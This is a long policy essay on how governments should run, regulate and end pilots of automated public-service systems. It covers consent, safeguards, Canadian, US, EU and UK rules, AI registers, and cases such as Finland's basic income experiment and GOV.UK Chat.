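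Requiring consent also limits what a trial can show. Ranchordás recommends that participation be voluntary as far as possible and that participants represent the population, but these aims conflict. The office could ask for volunteers and then draw lots to decide which of them use the automated service. The comparison would be fair, but its results would apply only to the kind of people who volunteer. If applicants with complicated finances mostly choose a caseworker, the office will learn little from the pilot about the cases most likely to go wrong.

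Finland faced this problem when it tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018. Kela, the national social insurance institution, randomly selected 2,000 unemployed people and paid them €560 a month without conditions (Kangas, *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*). The planners made participation compulsory because volunteers would probably have been more active than other unemployed people (Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues, *Evaluation of the experiment*).

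Other protections partly made up for the lack of consent. Parliament authorised the experiment by law, and before it began, Kela had to publish the program it used to draw the sample. Anyone whose earlier benefits had been worth more than €560 could still receive the difference. According to *Removing Welfare Traps*, a study of the experiment's effects on employment, people who were out of work had the same disposable income as before. Those who found a job kept the €560, so they were better off. But the president signed the law only three days before the experiment started, which left participants almost no time to object.

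The Finnish experiment is a good argument for compulsory participation when nobody can end up worse off, but a weak one for compelling people to join a pilot that may wrongly refuse them housing support. Medical ethics committees can similarly sometimes waive consent for studies that carry minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver.

Clinical trials also differ from the housing pilot in ways that affect what Mira is owed. A new drug normally keeps the same formula throughout a trial, while the pilot's software changes every week. More importantly, doctors often don't know which treatment will help a patient, which is why it is acceptable to assign treatments at random. But a caseworker can often determine from Mira's file, on the same day, whether she qualifies for support. The office can therefore prevent much of the harm of a wrong refusal while still testing the software,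 whereas doctors can rarely prevent comparable harm while testing a new drug.

### Five safeguards and their costs

If the office had started in shadow mode, Mira would have received whatever the caseworker granted, and the supplier could have made its weekly changes without affecting anyone. Shadow mode would add a delay of perhaps three months, and staff would need time to review disagreements between the system and caseworkers. The office would still need a live pilot afterwards, but it should run that pilot with a single version and allow only urgent corrections.

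A version log would let the tribunal examine the system that refused Mira and let the office find others affected by the same fault. It would also improve the evidence, because evaluators could see which version produced each result. But the supplier would have to keep old versions working, and the office would have to keep applicants' data until the appeal deadline has passed, which creates a privacy risk. Recording and checking every change would also slow the supplier down, though this may be useful if it leads to fewer updates.

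A caseworker could decide each refused application again from the original documents before the refusal takes effect. This would probably have helped Mira more than any other safeguard, because she could have received her money without appealing. If the system refuses 30% of 2,600 applications and each new decision takes 40 minutes, the work would take 520 hours, or about 14 weeks for one full-time caseworker.

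The re-decision provides good evidence on wrong refusals but none on wrong approvals or underpayments. The caseworker may also tend to agree with a refusal if she knows the software made it. The office can reduce both problems by mixing in some approved applications and hiding the software's answers.

*AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for software to help allocate humanitarian aid, makes "queue-not-reject" a hard constraint and cites Robodebt among its reasons. A similar rule for housing support would let the software send Mira's application to a caseworker but never refuse it. The office would need to set a time limit, because a year in the queue is little better than a refusal.

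Paying Mira the €300 a month she missed only gives her what the law already promised. Compensation would also cover the consequences, such as late fees, loan interest or the cost of moving. Some clinical research schemes are a useful model because they pay injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless, which would be hard for Mira to do against three organisations. The office has to set aside money for compensation and staff time to examine claims. People in the trial may also report more mistakes than people outside it because they have more to gain. This helps the office find errors, but it makes the number of complaints a poor way to compare the two groups.

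A guarantee against loss can also affect the evidence. About 40% of the people who received the Finnish basic income were entitled to additional unemployment benefits and had to meet the usual conditions to get them. The guarantee protected their income but prevented the experiment from fully testing an unconditional benefit on them.

**A seat for affected groups.** Tenants and benefit advisers may notice problems that engineers and managers miss, such as an online form with no place for wages that change every week. But Bovens observes that public panels often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions, and Amsterdam's Participation Council could not stop the welfare pilot it opposed. A seat would make the office accountable to tenants only if their representatives could see the results, demand answers and at least force a public decision on whether to continue. The office would have to train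 and pay the representatives, and wait for their meetings.

Their requests may also limit what the office can learn from the trial. They might ask it to exclude anyone at risk of eviction, which would be a reasonable way to protect people in Mira's position. But the office would then not learn how the system treats those applicants until the full launch. It would be better for caseworkers to decide their applications while the software assesses the same files in shadow mode.

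## Legal duties during a trial

Statutes on benefits, discrimination and privacy generally make no exception for trials. If a housing office refuses an applicant in breach of them, the refusal is as unlawful in the first week of a pilot as it would be three years after launch. In 2020, for example, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for a trial of live facial recognition was deficient, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

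Government rules written specifically for algorithms are less consistent. Some apply from the first live case, and others mainly once a system is in full use. Suppose a national housing department tests a machine learning tool that predicts which applicants are closest to losing their homes. For three months, the tool ranks 2,000 live applications, and caseworkers take them in that order but make every decision themselves. The ranking still affects how long people wait. If all the applications are waiting on the first day and staff clear them at a steady pace, the person at the top hears almost at once and the person at the bottom waits three months.

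### Canada: the first affected client

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments. Its 2023 text covers systems "in production" and excludes those "operating in test environments". A pilot could fall under either description, because it is a test run in the production environment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* resolves this by counting a pilot as production if its "outputs contribute to decisions that impact some clients". A system in a sandbox or laboratory stays outside the directive as long as nobody uses its results to make decisions about real clients, and the same reasoning would exempt shadow mode.

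The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, limited the exclusion to systems used "solely for research and experimentation purposes". The guide, last updated in June 2025, uses the same phrase. Without "solely", a department could call any pilot an experiment. Canada still has no general AI law, according to *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), so the directive matters more there than it would elsewhere.

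The housing tool would fall under it, because the guide lists triage by "machine-defined criteria" as an example of a covered use. Before the first live case, the department would have to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). A tool that could leave someone waiting until after an eviction should rate above Level I. At Level II and above, the department must give applicants plain-language notice and publish the findings of an expert review. At Level III and above, a human must also make the final decision.

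The 2023 text also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, when Robodebt could have been stopped over its legal problem. Departments that use proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version, so a tribunal could examine the version used to refuse Mira.

But the guide excludes systems that merely "automate calculations" or apply clear statutory criteria, such as a minimum age. The department that wants a system makes the first decision on whether it is excluded, and a department could have presented Robodebt's averaging as a calculation. The better reading is that averaging replaced a caseworker's judgement about when someone had earned the money, and so falls within the directive.

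### The American exemption for pilots

In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House body that oversees US federal agencies, set out its rules for agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also known as M-25-21. This memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the "minimum risk management practices" it requires for high-impact AI, which include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. ML Strategies, a consultancy, lists access to housing among the decisions that can make a system high-impact.

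The fourth section of the memorandum exempts a pilot from these practices if, broadly, it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks it, and people get notice and a chance to opt in where possible. The housing trial could probably qualify. Its three months and 2,000 applicants are limited by any ordinary standard, and because the opt-in is required only where possible, the department could omit it if it would spoil the ranking.

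The agency would still have to list the housing pilot in a public annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to give each pilot's start date and describe what the system produces. But agencies have to answer the nine questions on risk, including whether anyone tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal, only for "fully deployed" high-impact systems. The public could therefore learn that the housing pilot exists without learning what protects the applicants.

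An agency can also ask its Chief AI Officer to waive a practice for a particular system. An officer who grants a waiver must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

Even without an exemption, it is hard to work out when to assess a system. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that agencies and suppliers struggled to tell at what stage of a purchase they should assess risks and impacts. If a department waits until just before it signs the full contract, the people in the pilot will already have been exposed to the risks.

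### Article 60 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act excludes research and testing that take place before a system reaches the market, but this exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". Live use therefore counts from the first case unless the test meets the conditions for a sandbox or those of Article 60. Article 60 lets a supplier test a high-risk system on real people without treating the test as a launch. Its main conditions are as follows:

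- The national market surveillance authority approves a testing plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the supplier may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit answer.
- The supplier registers the test in an EU database. Only the authorities can see the entry unless the supplier agrees to publish it.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
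- The people in the test give "freely-given informed consent" and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- The department can reverse or disregard what the system produces.

The housing tool is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. If the money runs out before every application is reached, the order of applications affects who gets help, so the supplier would have a weak case if it argued that the tool only puts them in order.

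Consent is especially difficult to handle when a system ranks applicants. If 300 of the 2,000 applicants refuse, the department cannot put them at the end of the queue, because refusing must not count against them. It could give them a separate queue with 15% of the caseworkers and handle their applications in order of arrival. They would also serve as a comparison group, although not a random one. The last condition is even harder to meet, because an applicant who has already waited ten weeks cannot get that time back, even if caseworkers then ignore the ranking.

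Article 60 also covers only tests done before a system goes on the market. Many departments pilot finished products from a catalogue, which counts as using them, so the Act's ordinary duties apply.

Most of those duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one, while Article 60 has applied since the earlier date. A department that starts its pilot this winter therefore gains little from Article 60, which mostly offers relief from duties that are not yet in force. Departments even have a reason to hurry, because a public body with a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. A department therefore has an incentive to describe its pilot as real use to get the later deadline.

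### Data protection and the British transparency standard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills part of this gap. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment "prior to the processing" whenever the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, with no exception for pilots. The number of people involved can affect the level of risk, but a small trial can still need an assessment. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require one. The housing tool shows at least three, regardless of the trial's size: it scores people, it uses new technology, and the people it scores are vulnerable. An assessment would be necessary even in shadow mode, because the tool would process the same files.

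The GDPR also requires the department to tell applicants how it uses their data, but not normally to obtain their consent. A public body can usually use the data because its legal task requires it, and the regulation's preamble says people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has power over them. The AI Act separately requires consent to take part in a test, but an applicant facing eviction is under the same pressure when asked for that consent.

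A ranking may also count as a decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If caseworkers always follow the tool's order, an applicant could argue that an automated decision determined how long she waited. If that argument succeeded, the department would need a specific legal basis for the decision, and she could demand that a person review her place in the queue.

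In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing national lists of the processing that needs a data protection impact assessment with common EU lists. Britain has kept the assessment in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, relaxed the British rules on fully automated decisions but kept the right to have a person review them.

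The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is Britain's template for telling the public about algorithmic tools. It covers tools that have "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or that deal directly with the public. A record can list a tool's phase as "Beta/Pilot", so trials can be included. The standard is government policy rather than a statute. It is compulsory for ministries and some of their agencies, but only recommended for local councils, which handle most applications from people who are losing their homes.

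Canada and the United States have a similar gap. The Canadian directive and the American memorandum bind only federal bodies, but provinces run most Canadian welfare and local housing agencies run most American rent assistance. This is why the example needed a national department. In the EU, by contrast, the GDPR and the AI Act apply to village councils as well as ministries.

### One tool under four sets of rules

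| | Impact assessment | Notice | Consent | Registration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, published before the first live case | Yes, from Level II | No | The published assessment serves as a record | Existing routes, which the department must point out |
| United States, exempt pilot | Not under the memorandum | Where possible | Where possible | Yes, without the risk questions | Existing routes |
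| EU, under Article 60 | Yes, for data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, but normally hidden from the public | Existing routes, plus a request to disregard the output |
| EU, ordinary use | Yes, for data protection; also for fundamental rights from December 2027 | Yes | No | From December 2027 | Existing routes |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for data protection | Yes | No | Yes for a ministry, voluntary for a council | Existing routes |

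The appeal rights listed in the table offer less protection than they appear to, because people can usually appeal only against a decision such as a refusal, and an applicant who is 1,900th in the queue has not had one. She can complain about the delay, or in some countries ask a court to review it, but the trial may be over by then. In Canada, the department could address this in its own assessment, for example by committing to a maximum wait of six weeks whatever the tool predicts. None of the rules in the table sets such a limit.

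### Experimental clauses

The trial itself may also break a rule. If the housing statute requires staff to deal with applications in the order they arrive, an impact assessment cannot make the ranking lawful. The department would need an experimental clause, which allows a departure from ordinary rules for a limited time, place or group.

Article 83 of the Dutch Participation Act, the country's main welfare statute, lets the government depart by decree from certain parts of the act, normally for up to three years, to look for better ways of getting people into work. A broader clause would be more convenient for officials but harder to defend. Germany's constitution requires any statute that lets ministers make regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of those regulations, so a clause allowing a minister to suspend "any rule that hinders innovation" would probably be unconstitutional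 there.

France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental provisions in statutes and regulations "for limited purposes and duration" (Article 37-1). Article 72 lets local authorities depart from national rules on an experimental basis, but not where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right are at stake. For example, a town could perhaps test handling applications in a different order, but it could not suspend the right to challenge a refusal.

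National clauses also cannot override EU law. A parliament in the EU can change its housing statute for a trial, but the department must still carry out the assessment the GDPR requires.

Section 1115 of the US Social Security Act is an experimental clause for benefits. It lets the health secretary waive certain rules for an "experimental, pilot, or demonstration project" that is likely to promote a programme's objectives. Arkansas used it in 2018 to make some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, report their working hours, at first only online. More than 18,000 people lost their cover within months. A federal court stopped the project in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2020, because the secretary had not properly considered how many people would lose the cover that Medicaid exists to provide. The Supreme Court later set the appeal ruling aside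 because the dispute had become moot, so the ruling is no longer binding. Its reasoning is still useful for other trials, because the secretary had to consider whether the scheme served the programme's purpose even though it was called an experiment.

### How trials appear in public registers

An algorithm register should let people find out that a trial is under way and, later, what happened to it. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened some of the first registers in 2020. Two studies from 2026 show how much information national registers make public.

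The American one is by Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, who compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Over that time the number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611. The entries had no lasting identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title, description and office, and traced 1,332 systems from 2024 to 2025. Of these, 171 had been at the pilot stage in 2024:

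| Stage in 2025 | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still a pilot | 62 | 36% |
| Deployed | 51 | 30% |
| Retired | 29 | 17% |
| Back in development or purchase | 21 | 12% |
| Unclear | 8 | 5% |

The first row shows that 62 systems remained at the pilot stage, but not whether agencies kept them there to avoid further duties. A pilot that began shortly before one inventory could reasonably still be running at the next. The 2024 form also had no stage called "pilot", so the study used "Implementation and Assessment" as the nearest equivalent. The 29 retired systems are a good sign, because they suggest that some agencies do stop. Five systems moved from deployed to pilot, which would end the duty to answer the risk questions for any that were high-impact, but the study does not report how many were.

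Agencies can also avoid these duties by reclassifying a system, and this route is better documented. In 2024, 272 of the matched systems counted as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of them no longer counted as high-impact, so their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments or appeals. Of these, 28 had moved straight to "not high-impact", a change that required no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. Some of the changes may have been correct. But the housing department could reclassify its system too, since agencies rated only about half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact.

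Answers also changed for systems that stayed on the list. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score could lead to stricter requirements for people in its case management. In 2024 the department reported an established process for contesting the outcome, but in 2025 it reported that the law ruled out an appeal. Das and colleagues found no explanation for the change, and someone who read only the later inventory would not know that the answer had changed.

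Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production. Some descriptions contain phrases such as "pilot only", but the examples named in the study are research tools for government lawyers, not systems that rank the public. The directive's duties depend on whether a system is already affecting clients, which a reader cannot tell from "in development" alone.

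Das and colleagues also noted that few entries mention a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public one. The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules, since about 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, and many, such as translation software, make no decisions about clients. But Chinook, a tool used in processing visa applications, does not appear in the register by name, despite years of public concern about it. The department may have listed it under another description, but someone refused a visa would have no way of knowing.

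### Should small trials have lighter duties?

The main argument for lighter duties is that paperwork takes about as much work for 200 people as for 200,000. If an impact assessment and an expert review take three months, a department may skip the three-month pilot and go straight to a national launch, which is a worse outcome. Some of the information an assessment requires can also only come from a trial, such as how often caseworkers will overrule the housing tool. The Government of Canada similarly says it leaves research out of the directive to avoid discouraging people from exploring new technology.

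This argument holds for only some duties. A statistical study of bias can wait when a pilot is too small to produce a reliable answer, and a short expert review may be enough for 2,000 applications. But an applicant who loses her home because of a bad ranking is harmed just as much in a small trial as in a large one. In either case, she needs notice, an explanation, a person who can correct the ranking, and a lawyer's opinion on whether the method is legal. These are also fairly cheap. Notice of the housing trial, for example, would be one paragraph in a letter the department already sends.

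The opposite risk is that an agency keeps calling a system a pilot for as long as the label is useful. New York's chatbot was still in beta when the city closed it after more than two years. An exemption for pilots increases the incentive to do this, because an agency that declares its pilot finished takes on new duties even though the system hasn't changed. This can happen without any dishonesty if officials keep putting off a tedious job.

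Canada's approach largely removes the incentive, because the duties depend on whether the system affects anyone rather than on what the department calls it. Its weakness is enforcement, as the Chinook case suggests. Article 60 offers another remedy by limiting trials to six months, extendable by six more. That limit is harder to stretch than a general requirement that a pilot be "limited". The United States could add a similar limit without collecting new information, because agencies already report each pilot's start date. OMB could require answers to the nine risk questions for any high-impact pilot more than a year old.

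## From trial to decision: expanding, changing or stopping

A time limit on a trial forces someone to decide what happens next, but it does not ensure that they use the results. The usual definition of a policy experiment assumes that they will use them. Innovation Growth Lab (2026) quotes the OECD's definition, in which the goal is to find out whether a government should scale up a measure or phase it out. Most research on whether decision-makers use trial results covers policies rather than software, but ministers and senior officials make the final decision in both cases.

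### Three job guarantees

Harbuzova (2026), in *The Politics of Experimental Policymaking*, a doctoral thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, compares three schemes that created jobs for people who had been out of work for a long time. The work was voluntary, suited to the person and useful to the area. Harbuzova interviewed 18 people who had started, managed, evaluated or carried out the schemes:

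| | Zero Long-Term Unemployment Territories (France) | MAGMA (Austria) | Kinofelis (Greece) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Who started it | Non-profit groups and politicians | Lower Austria's employment service | The labour ministry |
| Who could expand it | Parliament and the government | The labour ministry and the national employment service | The labour ministry |
| What happened | A second experimental term, 2021–2026 | Ended in 2024 | Became a national programme, later reduced |

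Reputable researchers evaluated MAGMA with a randomised trial, registered their method in advance, and found that the scheme worked. The conservative government used its own assessment, which looked at financial efficiency instead of social and economic effects, and told the local media that the scheme was "costly". MAGMA's founder became a regional leader of the Social Democrats and was ready to revive it if they won the 2024 election, but they lost. Abroad, the United Nations cited the scheme in its case for job guarantees, and an EU fund invited countries to pilot similar schemes.

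In Greece, the ministry had already decided to run Kinofelis and used the evaluation to find out how to run it better, so the "pilot" was the first phase of a rollout.

The French scheme survived because its managers planned how to win political support. They presented it to the left as help for excluded people and to the right as more freedom for local areas, and parliament voted unanimously for a second term. But interviewees said that the labour ministry was reluctant to make the scheme permanent, partly because the ministry would lose money and control to local bodies. The official evaluation was also less favourable than the scheme's internal ones, and its method left out benefits such as new local economic activity.

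Harbuzova concludes that political preference counts at least as much as evidence in deciding whether a pilot has succeeded. The three cases support this, but they don't show that the politicians were wrong. A scheme can help everyone who joins it and still cost more than a government wants to pay. If the Austrian employment service and the ministry had agreed on a maximum cost per job before the trial, neither could easily have chosen its own measure of success. Most of the interviewees had worked on the schemes, so their explanations of ministers' motives come from one side of the dispute.

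### Credit, blame and the next election

Two related studies draw on 66 interviews with officials in 2022 and 2023, 32 in Estonia and 34 in Finland. In *The politics of experimental policymaking* (2025), Raudla, Sarapuu and colleagues ask whether politicians expect credit or blame from an experiment.

Finnish officials mostly described experiments as a source of political credit. A minister can announce a pilot sooner and more cheaply than a reform, and if it fails, she can say she saved the country from a bigger failure. Coalition partners who cannot agree on a permanent measure can also agree to try it for a while. Estonian officials expected experiments to bring them blame for wasting money or for admitting that the government didn't know the answer.

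The Estonian view is odd, since launching an untested reform for everybody ought to be riskier than running an experiment. Raudla and colleagues suggest that experiments fail quickly, visibly and in numbers, whereas a reform's failure can take years to show. Robodebt fits this explanation well. Its 2015 pilot showed within weeks that most people did not respond, but the government defended the national scheme for years.

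Finland has higher public trust in government and more experience with experiments, including a national programme to promote them. Its media also appear more forgiving. The two countries differ in too many ways to tell from the interviews which of these differences matters most.

The second study, *It is about time!* (2024), examines the effect of elections. In early 2021 Finland began a pilot, due to run until the end of 2024, that moved employment services from the state to municipalities. Before the election in spring 2023, the government decided to extend the change to every municipality from 2025. The first results came after that decision and showed no significant difference between the pilot municipalities and a comparison group that researchers had constructed from other places. Politicians wanted to finish the reform while they were still in office and to compensate the municipalities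 for losing health and social services in another reform.

Trial results sometimes influence whether a government continues a policy. When Finland dropped employers' social security contributions in part of the north, employment did not rise, and the government did not continue the policy. But if a trial ends after an election, its results may go to a government that never wanted it. This happened with Finland's basic income experiment, whose results came out after the government that had ordered it left office. The problem is worse in Estonia, where coalitions often last only one or two years.

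Raudla and colleagues interviewed civil servants but no elected politicians, so their evidence shows what officials believe politicians want. That belief can still prevent a trial, because an official who expects a minister to refuse one may never propose it.

### Randomised trials and design experiments

Officials in the two countries also disagreed about which trials are worth learning from. According to Onno, who worked on the same project, Finnish officials regarded randomised trials as the most convincing basis for changing a policy, because the results of other pilots could have other explanations. They acknowledged that a randomised trial requires the team to define the options in advance and works poorly when circumstances change. None of the Estonian officials considered randomisation necessary for learning. Some preferred design experiments, in which a team revises a solution after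 each round of feedback until it works acceptably.

The two methods suit different decisions. A benefits office can use a randomised trial to find out whether its software speeds up payments enough to justify the cost. If the office has already decided to write to claimants and wants a letter they understand, it will produce one sooner through rounds of revision than through a trial.

Design experiments are poor points at which to decide whether to stop a project, however, because teams naturally respond to a bad round by running another. After Estonia reformed its state budget in 2020, critics complained that the new format was not transparent. In 2022 the finance ministry invited users, including journalists who had complained, to help redesign how it presented the figures. The exercise may well have produced a clearer document, but ministers did not want to abandon the reform itself, so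 the experiment could not test it.

### Who learns from an autonomous bus

City pilots usually involve several organisations that want to learn different things. *Learning from public sector innovation pilots* (Müür and Karo, 2025) treats autonomous buses as a problem of both creating knowledge and using it. This distinction is useful because the organisation that gains the knowledge may not be the one that has to decide whether to expand, change or stop the trial.

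There have been many pilots. Krikščiūnas and Dvorak (2026), in *Smart Mobility in Public Transport*, used 46 written sources and no interviews to compare trials in regular traffic between 2017 and 2024. They counted 11 in Estonia, two in Latvia and one in Lithuania, excluding several that ran only in pedestrian or closed areas. Metropolia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, reports about a hundred pilots across Europe by 2019, typically with EU funding.

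A company learns from a trial how to improve its product. In Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn, a self-driving vehicle covered more than 2,000 kilometres and carried over 500 people. Ülemiste City reports that during the project the partners kept developing the vehicle and its software, including a system that showed the buses' movements at the stops. The companies can use this knowledge in any city that buys from them.

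What a project team learns about running a pilot can easily be lost when the funding ends and its members move to other jobs. Sohjoa Baltic, which tested small electric buses in six urban areas, turned its experience into a roadmap with legal and organisational advice, *Starting Your Own Pilot* (2020). Its partners then took the sensible next step of continuing in a new project, Sohjoa Last Mile, which aimed to remove the safety person from the bus.

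The city administration needs to know what such buses cost before it decides whether to run them as a regular service. Metropolia estimates that the driver accounts for up to 60% of the cost of public transport. Suppose a conventional bus costs €100 an hour, of which €60 is the driver. If the autonomous bus costs the same apart from staff, and an equally paid operator sits on board, the city saves nothing. If one operator can supervise three buses from a control room, the cost falls to €60 an hour per bus. The case for buying therefore depends on how many buses one person can safely supervise. Sohjoa Baltic could not test this in its pilots because they always had an operator on board.

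The trials could show whether removing the operator was realistic. Early trials in Tallinn found that the buses failed to recognise traffic lights and needed manual control at pedestrian crossings. Passengers were highly satisfied, but that does not help the city much if it cannot afford the service. A city could reasonably decide to wait until a bus can legally and safely run without an operator on board, as long as it records that decision and does not simply join the next project.

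American cities had similar difficulties. *Pilot project purgatory? Assessing automated vehicle pilot projects in US cities*, a study based on documents and interviews with planners, found that the pilots' goals had little connection with the cities' transport goals, and that cities learned little from one pilot to the next. In *Do we really need another pilot?*, Steckler (2021) drew 31 lessons from 220 transport pilots. The basic advice was to settle the goals, design every activity to meet them, and write an evaluation report.

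### Helsinki's short pilots

Helsinki's agile piloting programme makes trials cheaper and shorter. The city describes a need, invites companies to propose solutions, and buys a few small pilots that run for some months in a real neighbourhood. In Kalasatama, a former harbour area where the programme took shape, a pilot typically cost a few thousand euros. With so little money at stake, nobody has much reason to continue with a bad idea.

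A company that takes part in a pilot gains real users and a city it can name as a customer. The project staff learn how to find residents willing to test a product and whom to ask for permission, which they can reuse in the next round. The department that would run the product learns much less if the project staff do everything for it. If the street maintenance department never used a new sensor during the pilot, it still doesn't know how long repairs take or whether the sensor works with its software.

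Small pilots are also easy to forget, even when they succeed. The department may have no budget for the product, and the city normally has to hold a separate tender before buying it. Intelligent Transport's *Helsinki smart mobility pilots deemed a success* reported that testing was continuing at the city's mobility lab beside West Harbour after a smart transport project ended. In the next pilot, an EU-funded fleet of three robot buses would run for 50 days to test whether an on-demand service was feasible. The pandemic kept passengers off the buses at first, so the early runs could test the driving but not demand for the service.

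Whether such pilots succeed depends on what the city wanted from them. *What is successful policy experimentation?* (Mattocks, 2025) argues that an experiment should be judged by how people set it up and carry it out, as well as by its outcomes. On this view, a careful pilot that leads a city to reject a product has succeeded. That is right, provided the city actually rejects the product. Helsinki could check this by asking the responsible department to record, within three months of each pilot, whether it will buy, change or drop what it tested, and why.

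### Pilots that fade away

A pilot can end with a good report but have no effect on the service. States of Change's *The challenge of innovation pilots* attributes this to the expectation that a pilot will deliver a finished solution. People then ask only whether the pilot worked, most of the practical lessons get lost, and the organisation has rarely secured the next steps.

Funding makes this more likely. A grant may pay for a test but not for the years of operation afterward. When the grant runs out, the city must find money in a budget it settled months earlier, while a new grant is available for testing something else. Regulations can have the same effect. According to a market consultation published on TenderNed, the Dutch government's procurement platform, several interviewees complained that prototype vehicles could get only temporary approval. Nobody could be sure of continuing after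 the pilot, which weakened the case for investing in it.

Governments also run some pilots without intending to base a decision on them. Nesti (2024), in *The politics of piloting*, examines minimum income pilots in Barcelona and Utrecht and notes that governments use pilots to overcome obstacles and improve relations with the groups involved, as well as to gather evidence. A city may achieve the first two aims without expanding the scheme. Running a pilot for those aims is legitimate if participants know about them, but people who accept the risks of a trial because it is supposed to improve a service have a right to expect the government to use the results.

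### Pilots that never end

The opposite failure is a pilot that becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. New York's chatbot remained a "beta" for more than two years, but most cases are less conspicuous and usually involve contracts, past spending and staff habits.

A contract can make continuing a pilot the easiest choice. Suppose a housing office signs a six-month pilot contract that it can extend by a year. An official can extend it with a short memo, while replacing the supplier requires a new tender. By the end of the pilot, the supplier may also hold the applicants' records in its own format. If the office extends the contract to avoid disruption, it will have even more records to move a year later.

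Past spending makes stopping a pilot look wasteful. Suppose an office has spent €900,000 on a pilot. The software will cost €300,000 a year to run, while caseworkers could do the same work equally well for €250,000. The €900,000 is gone whatever the office does, so it should ignore that sum and save €50,000 a year by stopping. But the official who stops the pilot has to explain a €900,000 loss, which they could avoid by continuing.

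Staff changes during the pilot can make this mistake a reasonable choice. Experienced caseworkers leave or move to other jobs, and new ones learn to work only with the software. If hiring and training replacements would now cost €200,000, the office would need four years to recover that money from the annual saving of €50,000. A manager who has to balance next year's budget will keep the software, even though it never did better than the old method.

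The office can avoid this trap by keeping enough caseworkers on the old process until it has made a decision. It pays for some duplicated work, but it keeps a comparison group and a way to help people if the software fails.

Kinofelis shows that legal status and public support can also keep a programme going. Later governments disliked the Greek scheme and reduced it, but it was popular, and closing it would have taken political effort. It was still running in 2026. That difficulty protected people who needed work, but it would also protect a bad automated system, so governments should not give a system permanent legal status until they have seen its results.

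### GOV.UK Chat and expansion in stages

A government can expand a pilot in stages instead of ending it or launching it nationally at once, and decide again after each stage. The British government did this with GOV.UK Chat, a language-model assistant that answers questions using the pages of its main website.

In late 2023 the Government Digital Service opened the assistant to about 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% found its answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The team also checked whether the answers were right, which many pilots would not have done, and concluded that they were not accurate enough for an official website. Some answers contained invented information. Some users underestimated this risk because they trusted GOV.UK, so a mistake there could do more damage than the same mistake on an unknown site.

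The service published these findings in January 2024 and kept working on the assistant. In November 2024 it began a second trial with up to 15,000 business users, who could reach the assistant from 30 of the website's business pages. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot a more ambitious assistant for GOV.UK, starting with support for people looking for work.

Expanding a trial from 1,000 to 15,000 people makes rare faults much more likely to appear. If a fault affects one user in 5,000, there is an 18% chance that it will affect anyone in a group of 1,000, and a 95% chance in a group of 15,000. Somebody still has to notice the fault, so the team has to check a sample of answers at every stage.

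Each stage should also test something the previous one could not. Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, points out that school reforms sometimes do well in pilots because they have unusually able teachers, but then have to rely on less talented ones when they expand. A benefits office that first tries its software with its best team should therefore try it next in an ordinary office with a backlog, rather than just give the best team more cases.

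How accurate an assistant needs to be depends on what it does. A café owner can check an answer about food hygiene against the official page. If an assistant fills in a benefit claim, a wrong figure may go straight into someone's payment. Good results from an assistant that answers questions are therefore a weak argument for launching one that fills in claims.

New York, by contrast, extended its chatbot to new subjects while it was still giving wrong answers. The British team was more responsible in deciding that its chatbot's answers were not good enough, but that decision relied on judgement. A limit set in advance, such as no more than one seriously misleading answer in 500, would make it harder for a minister in a hurry to decide that similar answers were good enough.

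### Should governments run fewer pilots?

One could conclude from this that governments run too many pilots. Suppose a housing office tests a chatbot that explains its application form, software that reads payslips, and an assistant that drafts letters. Each may pass its own test while a tenant who loses her job still has to send the same documents to three agencies. If employers already report wages to the tax authority every month, the government could use those figures and abolish most of the form, along with the need for software to explain it. On this view, small pilots help preserve a bad service by making each part slightly more bearable, and they occupy staff who could have redesigned it.

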